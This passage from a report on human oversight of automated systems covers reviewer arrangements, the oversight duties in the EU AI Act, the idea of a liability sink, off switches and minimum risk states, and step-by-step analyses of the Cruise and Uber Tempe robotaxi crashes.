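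Another option is the four-eyes principle, under which two people check the same decision. The EDPS distinguishes a second reviewer who sees the first one's decision from two reviewers who judge separately. Separate judgments are more informative, but the employer must still choose how to combine them. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations with 100 errors, the employer could add a second reviewer who is as accurate as the first (catching 70% of errors and wrongly overriding 5% of correct outputs) but makes unrelated mistakes.

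| Rule for overriding | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides alone | 70 | 45 | 925 |
| Either of two reviewers can override | 91 | about 88 | about 903 |
| Both reviewers must agree to override | 49 | about 2 | about 947 |

If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the second reviewer is useful only when both reviewers must agree. But that rule lets 51 errors through, which would be unacceptable if each could kill somebody. For the same reason, any worker should be able to press an emergency stop without a colleague's approval. As with two AI systems, the second reviewer adds much less if both reviewers rely on the same faulty record.

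A second person can also make the first less careful. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process and, by writing down each role, found a risk that two official overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. The employer can reduce this risk by giving each person a specific task, such as checking qualifications or looking for discrimination, and by saying who makes the final decision.

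Preston and colleagues provide little evidence on whether real teams meet the conditions, because only one of the 22 York projects they reviewed studied the wider workplace. Researchers on that project used observations and interviews to study the people, tasks, tools, organisation and surroundings in the Welsh ambulance service. They also made a "people map", which Preston and colleagues recommend to other developers for finding everyone whose views they need. An employer could extend such a map to show who can carry out each intervention and how that person will hear about a problem. The map should also show what else that person may be doing at the time. Preston and colleagues warn that people who supervise several ships from shore may become overloaded and lose skills, so the one person able to steer may be busy with another vessel.

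### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes some of these conditions legal duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explains how the Act divides these duties between provider and deployer. Under Article 14, the provider, which develops the system, must choose suitable oversight measures and either build them in or tell the deployer to carry them out. Under Article 26, the deployer, which uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

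Sterz and colleagues analysed the text of the Act shortly before its final adoption in 2024. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so not every system needs every measure.

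Together, the two articles cover knowledge, authority and working controls fairly well. They cover skill only in part, because they require training but not recent practice. The listed measures don't include enough time to review a case, or a source of information separate from the system. Even if a provider supplied a good explanation screen and a stop button, and a deployer appointed a trained employee with full authority, she might have 20 seconds per case and no other way to check the facts. Sterz and colleagues also find little in the Act about overseers' intentions, although they think its penalties give companies a strong incentive to comply.

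A court might still find this arrangement unlawful. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, and Sterz and colleagues take this to mean that the measures must be able to reduce the risk. On that reading, a deployer that gives its overseers 20 seconds for a six-minute check could fail the general requirement even if it met every specific one. Deployers must also give their overseers "support", which could include time. Until courts or technical standards settle these points, companies will have to judge how much time and independent information the law requires.

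They have a while to do so, because the duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### The liability sink

A liability sink is a person who takes the blame for outcomes they could not have prevented. The reviewer in the earlier example receives 420 cases a day but can check only 70 properly. If she approves a wrong decision among the other 350, her name will be on the file, and her employer can say that a human made the decision. She has the authority to reject the decision but no realistic chance of finding the mistake.

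M. C. Elish called a similar role a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Boardman and McNeish connect this idea with "nominal" human control, in which an organisation includes people who have little or no influence over what the system does, mainly to satisfy a policy. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone*, Abbink argues that responsibility should always lie with people and never with an "autonomous system", but that users need a realistic chance to intervene. These demands are compatible because the people responsible can include the designers and managers who decided how much time the reviewer would have.

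Sterz and colleagues offer a principled reason not to blame the reviewer. They argue that a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. The reviewer lacked epistemic access to most of her cases, so on this account she was not morally responsible for the mistakes in them. The same reasoning would not excuse a colleague who had six minutes for each case but read the news instead. The argument concerns moral responsibility, and Sterz and colleagues warn that legal definitions differ.

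Blaming the reviewer also makes the next mistake more likely. The EDPS recommends that investigators look for causes in the design of the oversight, such as too many alerts or unclear procedures, before they ask why an individual failed to act. If they blame only the reviewer, her employer can replace her and leave the workload unchanged. Her successor may be more afraid of missing an error, but will have the same 420 cases a day and no more time to check them.

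## What replaces human intervention when a condition fails

An employer who admits that reviewers cannot catch a system's mistakes still has to decide whether to use it. In his post for the University of York, McDermid treats that decision as the remaining form of human control. The evidence people need before they let a system run depends on whether the system can stop at any moment without causing harm.

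### Systems that can safely switch themselves off

Where stopping is harmless, designers can add an automated off switch. McDermid's example is a computerised stock market that suspends trading in a share when its price leaves a defined range. The people who approve such a market can concentrate on whether the switch will detect undesirable behaviour reliably and act fast enough to prevent harm, instead of trying to predict everything that traders' programs might do. Checking the switch is usually easier, because it only compares a price with two limits and is far simpler than the trading programs.

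McDermid asks for evidence that the switch can detect when the system is about to cross the boundary of acceptable behaviour, so it has to act some way short of the boundary. Suppose a chemical reactor becomes dangerous at 200°C and its temperature can rise by 2°C a second. If the sensor takes 5 seconds to register a change and the cooling takes another 15 seconds to halt the rise, the switch must trip at or below

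200 − 2 × (5 + 15) = 160°C

If the reactor often reaches 165°C in normal use, the switch will keep shutting down the plant when nothing is wrong, and the staff will be tempted to disable the switch. In that case, the engineers need a faster sensor or faster cooling.

The switch also has to work in every situation where people will use the system, and shutting down must be safe and secure. McDermid notes that this becomes harder when a system learns and adapts in operation, since tests done before deployment may no longer apply a year later. The system's surroundings also change, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that recognising such changes in a complex environment is not simple and requires monitoring. One technique is out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs that differ from the system's training data.

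Share trading is an unusually easy case because a price is a number that a computer can read directly. No such number shows that a lending program has begun to treat one group unfairly. Someone would have to define unfair treatment and collect results from many applicants, and by then the program would already have wrongly refused some of them.

### A supervisor who knows only what the system shows

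McDermid asks for about as much assurance when the switch is in the hands of a supervisor with no independent knowledge. She depends on the system to reveal its own faults, just as an automated switch would. Let q be the probability that the system shows a sign of the fault in time, and r the probability that the supervisor then switches it off in time. Together they prevent the harm with probability

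q × r

which can never exceed q. If q is 0.95 and r is 0.9, they prevent the harm in 85.5% of cases. An automated switch that responds to the same sign and works 99.9% of the time would prevent it in 94.9%. The supervisor therefore gives the owner no reason to accept weaker evidence about q, and the owner now needs evidence about r too.

The comparison does not apply to a supervisor whose training lets her recognise an absurd reading, because McDermid counts training as an independent source.

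### Systems that have to keep going

A car on a motorway or a ship at sea cannot simply switch off, so it has to keep working until it reaches a minimum risk state. McDermid estimates that a car may need a few tens of seconds to slow down and pull over. A ship may need several days to reach port, or it may wait where it is for a rescue mission. He considers this the hardest case to assure, because developers must show that the system remains safe when something has already failed, possibly the AI itself.

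The difference between seconds and days matters a great deal. Suppose that once a system has developed one fault, further serious faults occur at random, on average once every 1,000 hours. The chance of another fault within t hours is

1 − e^(−t/1000)

The chance of a second fault is about 1 in 120,000 for a car that needs 30 seconds and about 7% for a ship that needs three days. Both figures are probably too low, since whatever caused the first fault, such as a fire or a flood, may also cause the next. A shipowner might reduce the risk by duplicating the engines or by planning for the ship to hold its position, although holding position is dangerous near rocks in a storm.

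In a 2024 article, McDermid and colleagues describe SACE, an eight-phase process that produces a safety case to support the decision whether to deploy a system. One phase covers what happens when the system leaves the conditions its designers intended and handing control back to a human operator is "impracticable or unethical". They think it unrealistic to assume that a system will never leave those conditions. Handing back control of a car would be impracticable if the driver needed ten seconds to take over and a flooded road was two seconds away. It would be unethical if the only person aboard had never learnt to drive.

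McDermid and colleagues also suggest that cars which share control with a driver may be more dangerous than ones with more autonomy, because people find it hard to supervise automation and take over from it. If so, a designer can sometimes make a system safer by removing the human from its emergency plan. The designer then has to prove that the machine can manage alone, and McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is not precise about how much evidence a safety case needs. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), SACE encourages developers to test a system in simulation across a wide range of scenarios but gives little guidance on how to do it.

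### Where human control ranks

Safety engineers commonly rank risk controls by how much they depend on people behaving correctly. In workplaces, the best control is to remove the hazard, followed by replacing it with something less dangerous, physical safeguards such as machine guards, instructions and training, and finally protective equipment. *AI Guardrails* (2024), a University of York white paper by McDermid and colleagues, ranks five kinds of risk control for AI. It places human control third, and only where people have enough time to exercise it. McDermid and colleagues call this placement debatable.

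The 2019 post uses a different order: human override, the off switch, then the minimum risk state. McDermid arranges them by how directly a human is in control, not by how well they work. A designer who took his order as a list of preferences would rely on a person first and consider automation only if the person proved inadequate. The hierarchy suggests trying to remove the hazard first, for instance by making a robot arm too weak to injure anyone.

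The hierarchy is only a rough guide, because people and machines both vary. A well-practised operator with separate instruments may be more reliable than a badly designed automated switch. Where either could be used, a designer would do better to measure how often each fails than to rely on the hierarchy.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran robotaxis in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), no remote supervisor watched them continuously either. Cruise therefore depended on confidence gained before operation and on the cars' ability to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition" after a collision.

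On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. Most of the timings below come from a reconstruction by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The time at which remote staff connected comes from Koopman's combined timeline.

| Seconds after the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
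|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote assistance staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in the wheels' rotation triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

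Cruise's software chose between an emergency stop and pulling over partly based on where the car had been hit. Just before the impact, the laser sensors it relied on detected only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly recorded a collision with the side of the car, which led it to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error, the software did not classify this as an acceptable place to stop. Exponent found no hardware or software faults that contributed to the crash. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

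McDermid and colleagues recommend analysing errors in a system's picture of the world separately from decisions that would be wrong even if that picture were perfect. The Cruise car's picture was clearly wrong, and with a correct one it would have stayed still. But Koopman also blames a design that let the car start moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, when it had just hit something its system registered as possibly a person. He argues that the car should have needed permission from the remote staff to move again.

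When the staff connected, the car was already pulling over, and their video was slightly delayed. If they connected at 5 seconds, they had less than 4 seconds to understand what they were seeing and act. They would have had much longer if the car had waited.

A monitor that compared the wheels and had no information about the woman triggered the stop at 5.8 seconds. The stop still limited the harm, because the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet, according to the commissioned investigation that Koopman cites. The monitor helped because it did not depend on the laser tracking that had gone wrong. An automated safeguard needs a separate source of information for the same reason a human supervisor does.

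*Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) uses San Francisco's robotaxis to argue that stopping in place is not always the safest way for a system to fail. Stranded Cruise cars had blocked traffic and emergency crews, and Koopman suspects that the resulting criticism encouraged Cruise to make its cars move out of the way. He also points out that the industry's definition of a "minimal risk condition" requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, so a car can reach it by a manoeuvre that injures someone. Evidence for a minimum risk state therefore has to cover the manoeuvre used to reach it, including whether anyone is under the car when the manoeuvre begins.

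Cruise's driving record could not have supplied this evidence. The crash was the first in which one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the same flaw could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet would have a 61% to 95% chance of driving five million miles without such a collision. To show with 95% confidence that these collisions happen less than once in 10 million miles, a company would need about 30 million miles without any. Cruise would have needed analysis or simulation to find the flaw, and its engineers would first have had to think of a person lying in front of the car.

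Cruise reported that it had changed the software so that the car would stay still in the same circumstances. Its review of driving data and simulations took about three weeks.

### Whether a decision to deploy is control

Someone could object that deciding to deploy a system is too remote from what the system does to count as control. An archer chooses when to release an arrow but does not control it in flight. Similarly, the managers who approved Cruise's software could do nothing to help the woman under the car. If approval were enough, a company could claim human control over any machine that someone had switched on.

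McDermid anticipates part of this objection by saying that control becomes less direct as people rely more on the technology. A decision to deploy can determine whether a hazard exists at all, which an operator usually cannot do. A regulator can also limit how badly robotaxis can hurt people by allowing them only on quiet streets at 20 mph, even though it cannot steer them. Unlike the archer, the people who deploy a fleet can usually withdraw it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, which prevented further accidents there but came too late to prevent the first.

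The objection is more convincing when the deployer cannot predict what the system will do. Without good evidence about its behaviour, he controls only whether to take the risk. It is therefore reasonable to call deployment a form of control if the people deciding have adequate evidence, can refuse and can change their minds later. But if a law requires that a human be able to intervene in individual cases, a company should not be able to satisfy it with a signed deployment form.

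### Whether regulators meet the conditions

Regulators who take over control may face the same problem. They need time to read a safety case, knowledge that does not all come from the company, and enough skill to find the weak points in the safety case's argument. McDermid partly accepts this. He wants regulators or others to approve the safety cases of complex systems, and says it will be necessary to ensure that regulators have the knowledge and skills to do so. But he doesn't explain how to ensure this, and he doesn't apply his requirements for time and independent knowledge to regulators.

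Of the three conditions, time is the easiest to provide before deployment, because a regulator can keep the system off the road until the review is finished, whereas an operator who hesitates may let an accident happen. Delay still has a downside, particularly if the system would save lives. Regulators lose this advantage once the system is running. Cruise met the DMV the day after the crash, and its driverless cars kept operating in California for another three weeks.

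During those weeks, regulators depended heavily on Cruise for what they knew. The DMV said that Cruise did not disclose the dragging at their first meeting and that the DMV learnt of it from another government agency. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in a report in the same Cruise filing that staff had played or tried to play the full video, but that internet problems had probably prevented some officials from seeing it properly. The staff did not mention the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew about it. The federal road safety regulator received the full video within hours, but according to Koopman, Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to that regulator.

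The investigation does not establish exactly what the DMV saw, because Quinn Emanuel did not interview any regulators and a forensic review could not determine which video Cruise had shown them. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors. Even by Cruise's account, officials could have missed the most important fact about the crash, because they were watching over a poor video link and nobody told them what to look for.

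Regulators could reduce this dependence by requiring companies to send them the car's original data after any serious injury, and by employing engineers who can interpret it. Regulators could also suspend a permit automatically until the data arrives, which would keep the fleet off the road while they investigate. A regulator who approves one or two of these systems a year gets little more practice than the supervisor of a machine that rarely fails, so regulators could maintain their skills by practising on safety cases in which a colleague has hidden an error.

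## How to test the conditions in a case, shown on the 2018 Tempe crash

A regulator can ask a company for evidence about its operators, but someone then has to decide whether it shows that the operators could intervene. In his University of York post, McDermid offers time, knowledge and skill as "criteria for responsible design" but gives no procedure for applying them to a particular accident. The steps below are this report's own. They take his conditions, and the ones he leaves out, in an order that follows ordinary practice in safety engineering.

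1. Name the harm and the intervention that would have prevented it. "Brake hard before the crossing" is specific enough to test, while "stay in control" is not.
2. Date the first cue the person could have noticed and the last moment when the intervention would still have worked, then compare the interval with the time people need.
3. List the facts the person needed and trace each one to its source.
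4. Find out when the person last practised the intervention, and in what conditions.
5. Check whether the person had authority and a working control, was paying attention and was willing to act.
6. Give each condition a verdict of met, not met or unknown, with the evidence for it.

Analysts need the verdict "unknown" because accident records are rarely complete. Without it, they may assume that an operator who failed lacked skill, when nobody recorded whether he had practised.

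### The crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. A single operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and the automated system, and to take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she was looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show.

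The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

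The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before it happened. Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second after such a prediction, because engineers worried that false alarms would make it brake violently. The operator was supposed to handle a real emergency, but the car gave her no signal that the second had begun. After that second, the car would brake hard only if that could avoid the collision completely. Hard braking could not do so, so the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently.

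| Seconds before impact | The car and Herzberg | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | The car approaches at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, 243 feet from the point of impact, as Herzberg enters the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and holds back braking | Still looking down |
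| About 1 | Braking is still on hold | Looks up |
| 0.2 | The alert sounds | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The car is travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

For the first step, the harm is Herzberg's death, and the simplest intervention is to brake hard enough to stop before reaching her. A full stop is stricter than necessary, because slowing the car may give a person who is still walking time to leave its path. Volvo simulated what its own automatic braking, which Uber had switched off, would have done with ideally working sensors. The brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before the actual impact. In 17 of 20 simulated versions of Herzberg's movements, she would have walked clear, and in the other three the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph.

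### When the clock starts and stops

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve, or within 3.5 seconds of the first detection. Both figures put the deadline about 2 seconds before impact. The car takes 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph, and investigators seem to have calculated the deadline by subtracting that from the time of impact.

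That is a cautious method, because a braking car covers less ground in 2.1 seconds than one that keeps its speed. At 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second, and with the braking of 9.0 metres per second squared that police measured at the site, the car stops in

19.7² / (2 × 9.0) ≈ 21.5 metres

At full speed it would cover that distance in about 1.1 seconds. The last useful moment was therefore closer to 1.1 seconds before the impact, or slightly earlier, since brakes take a moment to reach full force. The two deadlines differ by only 0.9 seconds, but that is nearly half of the NTSB's 1.9 seconds.

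The choice of first cue matters even more.

| Possible first cue | Seconds before impact | Time to start braking, by the NTSB's deadline | Time to start braking, by stopping distance | Verdict on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sensors detect Herzberg, and the operator has a clear line of sight | 5.6 | 3.5 seconds | 4.5 seconds | Met |
| The car leaves the curve | 3.9 | 1.9 seconds | 2.8 seconds | Met for most attentive operators |
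| Volvo's collision warning, if Uber had left it on | 2.5 | About 0.5 seconds | 1.4 seconds | Unknown |
| Herzberg appears in the dashboard video | About 2 | None | 0.9 seconds | Not met |
| The car's alert | 0.2 | None | None | Not met |

An analyst who counted the operator's time from the alert would conclude that nobody could have saved Herzberg. Counting from the first detection overstates the time the operator had. The operator had a clear view of Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the NTSB points out that the car was still in the curve, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane. The video understates what the operator could have seen, because investigators who visited at the same time of night found that people could see considerably more than the camera had recorded.

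It is reasonable to measure the available time from the first cue that appeared where the job required the person to look. Uber required its operators to watch the road, so the time is measured from when the car left the curve. If Uber had told them they could read until the car alerted them, the time would have been measured from the alert, and the time condition would not have been met.

The operator looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer just before it, so she needed roughly a second to see Herzberg and start to act. An operator who was already watching might have reacted as quickly, but she would first have had to decide that the car was not going to brake by itself. Uber expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, which encouraged them to wait.

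The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would "likely" have had enough time. How likely depends on how much operators' reaction times vary. If the median attentive operator needs 1.5 seconds to start braking, and times are as spread out as in the earlier lognormal example, about 32% of operators would miss the NTSB's deadline and about 11% would miss the later one. The time condition was probably met for this operator in this crash, but that does not show that Uber could rely on all 254 of its operators in Tempe to stop in time.

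### What the operator knew and had practised

To brake in time, the operator needed to know a few things, which came from different places.

| Fact | Source | Independent of the software? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone was crossing the road | Her own view through the windscreen | Yes |
| The car was not stopping | Her sense of its speed | Yes |
| The software might mishandle someone crossing there | Training and earlier drives | Largely |
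| The car would hold back emergency braking for a second | Uber, if it told her | No |

The first fact was the most important, and the operator could have learnt it just by looking. A police officer driving the same car towards a colleague with a bicycle could see the colleague from 637 feet away. The second fact was slightly harder to judge, because the car had begun to slow for a planned right turn. But it lost less than 1 mph between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before the impact, which an operator is unlikely to have mistaken for a response to Herzberg.

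Uber's training covered the system's limits and how to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such people. It is less clear whether they knew about the one-second delay. The operator in the crash could have managed without knowing about it, provided she braked as soon as she saw the danger. But an operator who believed that the car would brake hard in an emergency would have had a reason to wait for it to do so. The condition of independent knowledge is still met, because her own view of the road was enough to show that she should act.

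There is less evidence on skill. The operator had completed a three-week course and later refresher classes. The course included practice on a closed track with motorised dummies as pedestrians. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode since her training. Earlier on the night of the crash, she took manual control 3 seconds after the car warned her that it was about to disengage. None of this shows when she last had to brake hard without a warning.

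However, pressing a brake pedal is a familiar action for anyone who drives, and the NTSB ruled out inexperience as a factor, so "met" is a fair verdict on practised skill for braking. If only a precise swerve at 44 mph could have saved Herzberg, the verdict would have to be "unknown".

### Authority, controls and attention

The operator had full authority to take over, because Uber's procedures required her to. The controls also worked. Braking, steering or accelerating would switch off the automated system at once, and investigators found no mechanical fault. Nothing suggests she was unwilling to override the car, since she tried to steer away when she saw Herzberg.

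The operator was not paying attention. She looked down towards her phone for 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads. On her first lap of the route, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

| Condition | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Met, narrowly | 1.9 to 2.8 seconds to start braking after the curve |
| Independent knowledge | Met | A clear view of a lit road |
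| Practised skill | Met for braking | Training, 73 runs and ordinary driving experience |
| Authority | Met | Uber's procedures required her to intervene |
| Working control | Met | The brake and steering wheel overrode the system |
| Attention | Not met | She looked down for about 5 of the last 6 seconds |
| Willingness | Probably met | She steered when she saw Herzberg |

The operator and Uber shared responsibility for the operator's attention. Uber banned phones and filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

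About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car. It wanted to run more cars, and a new tablet made it easy enough for the driver to record unusual events alone. The second person had mainly taken notes, but could also have seen Herzberg and might have discouraged the driver from watching television.

The same steps can show how much Uber's later changes helped. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited its cars to 25 mph, which gives an operator about 6 seconds to start braking from the same 243 feet, instead of 2.8. It also addressed attention by restoring the second person and installing a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

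### York's analysis of who was responsible

Researchers at York, including McDermid, have analysed the same crash by asking who was responsible for what. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) draw a diagram of the people, institutions and AI systems involved, the tasks each had and the outputs passed between them. They then look for failures using a list of prompts, such as "missing", "late", "overloaded" and "misassigned". They adapted some of these prompts from methods engineers use to find hazards in industrial processes.

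For Tempe, they list eight findings and count all but the emergency response as causes of the crash. Four of the seven causes were Uber's: it did not monitor operators enough, analysed the risks poorly, switched off Volvo's automatic braking and had a weak safety culture. But only the operator was convicted, after she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court.

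The six steps show whether the operator could have prevented the death, and the diagram shows who else could have made it less likely. An investigator who used only the steps might stop after finding that the operator was not looking. The diagram alone would show that the car's warning was "late", but not how late it was or whether an earlier one would have helped.

As Ryan and colleagues argue, a prompter warning would have given the operator more time and partly made up for her inattention. But to give a distracted operator 3 seconds before the NTSB's deadline, it would have had to sound about 5 seconds before the impact, when the software had not yet detected that Herzberg was crossing. Uber later simulated the crash with improved software, which recognised her 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. A car that can warn of a pedestrian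 early enough can probably also brake for her, in which case it no longer depends on the operator.

*Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) adopts a test from legal philosophy that allows the crash to have seven causes. Something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together are sufficient for the outcome. In Tempe, one such set includes a person crossing, software that could not predict her path, automatic braking that was switched off and an operator who was looking down. If the operator had been watching, or Volvo's automatic braking had been on, the other conditions would probably not have been enough to kill Herzberg. The operator's looking down and the disabled braking are therefore both causes, and the test does not rank them.

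The test also does not settle who deserves blame. *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, a later white paper by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, bases moral responsibility on being answerable, meaning that others can fairly ask a person to justify what they did. Whether the person deserves blame then depends on their reasons. On this view, the operator has to answer for watching television, and Uber's managers for leaving her alone in the car.

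The operator does not fit the definition of a liability sink, because she had the time, knowledge and skill to prevent the death. She would have fitted it if the alert had been her only cue.

### What would count against McDermid's argument

The Tempe crash shows that a person can meet all three conditions and still fail. This doesn't contradict McDermid's claim that each condition is necessary, because he never said that meeting all three was enough.

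| | People regularly succeed | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions met | Fits the argument | Counts against sufficiency only |
| At least one condition missing | Counts against necessity | Fits the argument |

A condition would be in doubt if people regularly intervened successfully without it. Suppose Uber had given a realistic test to 60 operators who had not practised an emergency stop for two years, and 58 had stopped in time. Recent practice would then look unnecessary for this intervention.

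McDermid asks for knowledge to be available, and it was available to the Tempe operator, even though she did not know that Herzberg was there. Counting her inattention as missing knowledge would make the crash fit the argument as a failure with a condition missing. Analysts who count inattention this way only when a person fails can make almost any case fit, so they have to decide in advance what each condition covers, just as they have to decide how much is "enough".

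### Hindsight and missing successes

The known outcome of an accident is hard to ignore, as the police test in Tempe shows. The officer at the wheel could see a colleague from 637 feet, a distance that a car at 44 mph covers in almost 10 seconds. But that officer was driving at 5 mph and looking for a pedestrian. An operator on her 74th run had no reason to expect someone at that spot, so 637 feet is closer to the greatest distance at which she could have seen Herzberg than to the distance at which she would have. The NTSB partly allowed for this by considering where drivers normally look.

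An investigator can reduce hindsight bias by showing analysts the record only up to a certain moment and asking what the operator should do next. Some of the recordings should come from uneventful drives, so that analysts cannot assume something is about to go wrong. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of Tempe relied on knowing what had happened. They then tried their method on a tool for predicting complications of diabetes, before any accident had occurred.

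Accident reports also contain little information about how often people succeed. Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In one of them, an operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. This intervention is on the list only because it ended in a collision, and nobody would have filed a crash report if the operator had swerved into an empty space.

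Uber had a way to count successful takeovers. After each takeover, a tablet prompted the operator to record whether the event had been critical (potentially hazardous). Suppose, for illustration, that operators had made 199 successful critical takeovers and failed once, fatally. The failure rate would be 0.5%, but someone who read only the crash report would see one failure in one attempt.

Even 0.5% could be too low, because the tablet would not record times when an operator failed to act and the pedestrian jumped out of the way. To find those, someone has to check a sample of ordinary recordings for dangers the operator did not respond to. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, so there would have been plenty to sample.

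### Checking the verdicts with a second analyst

The choice of first cue in Tempe shows how two careful people can reach opposite verdicts from the same facts. A simple safeguard is for two analysts to judge a set of cases separately and compare their answers before discussing them. Some agreement will occur by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

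Suppose two analysts judge the time condition in 50 cases and agree on 40, or 80%. Each uses "met" for 60% of cases, "not met" for 30% and "unknown" for 10%. They would agree on 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of cases by chance alone. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.63, which is much better than chance but leaves a good deal of disagreement.

The ten disputed cases are often more useful than the agreement score. If the analysts differ because one measures the available time from the alert and the other from the first visible sign of danger on the road, they need a clearer rule about which cue to use. If they differ because the record is poor, the verdict should probably be "unknown". High agreement does not prove that the analysts are right, since both may know the outcome and be biased by it in the same way.

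### Testing before an accident

Companies can test whether their operators are able to intervene before anyone is killed. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) recommend asking what effect any "human in the loop" has and whether there is evidence of it. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did significantly worse overall than the better of the two alone. A company should therefore compare how a system performs with and without its operators. Uber could have tested whether its operators prevented more simulated collisions than the Volvo equipment it had switched off.

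The most direct test is to introduce faults in a simulator without warning. For Uber, the fault could have been a car that ignored a person crossing from the left after a curve. The operator would pass by braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. Suppose 60 operators face this fault and all of them pass. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 60 passes in a row is (1 − p)^60. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

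p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

So the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate in such conditions is below about 5%. If one operator fails, that limit rises to about 7.7%. A 5% limit may be acceptable where the automation rarely fails and a mistake does little damage, but it would be a weak guarantee if operators regularly had to save lives.

The calculation also assumes that the 60 trials are independent and resemble real work. Testing six operators ten times each would not be equivalent, because they would expect more faults after the first. With 254 operators in Tempe, Uber could have surprised 60 different people once each. To resemble real work, each fault would also have to come after a long, dull drive.

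A bigger problem with simulators is that few people would watch television while their employer was testing them. Uber already had better evidence of attention in its recordings. The operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, so there was roughly a one in three chance that she would be looking away when a hazard arose at a random moment. A supervisor who checked ten random moments from that trip would have had about a 98% chance of catching her at least once.

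When a company cannot run enough trials, engineers can estimate the chance of human error instead. SPAR-H, a method developed for American nuclear power plants, starts with a basic error rate and adjusts it for factors such as stress, task complexity, training and the time available. If the time is inadequate, the method treats failure as certain, however good the operator is. An engineer who applied it to the alert in Tempe would therefore have reached the same conclusion as from the timeline, that the operator had too little time to respond.

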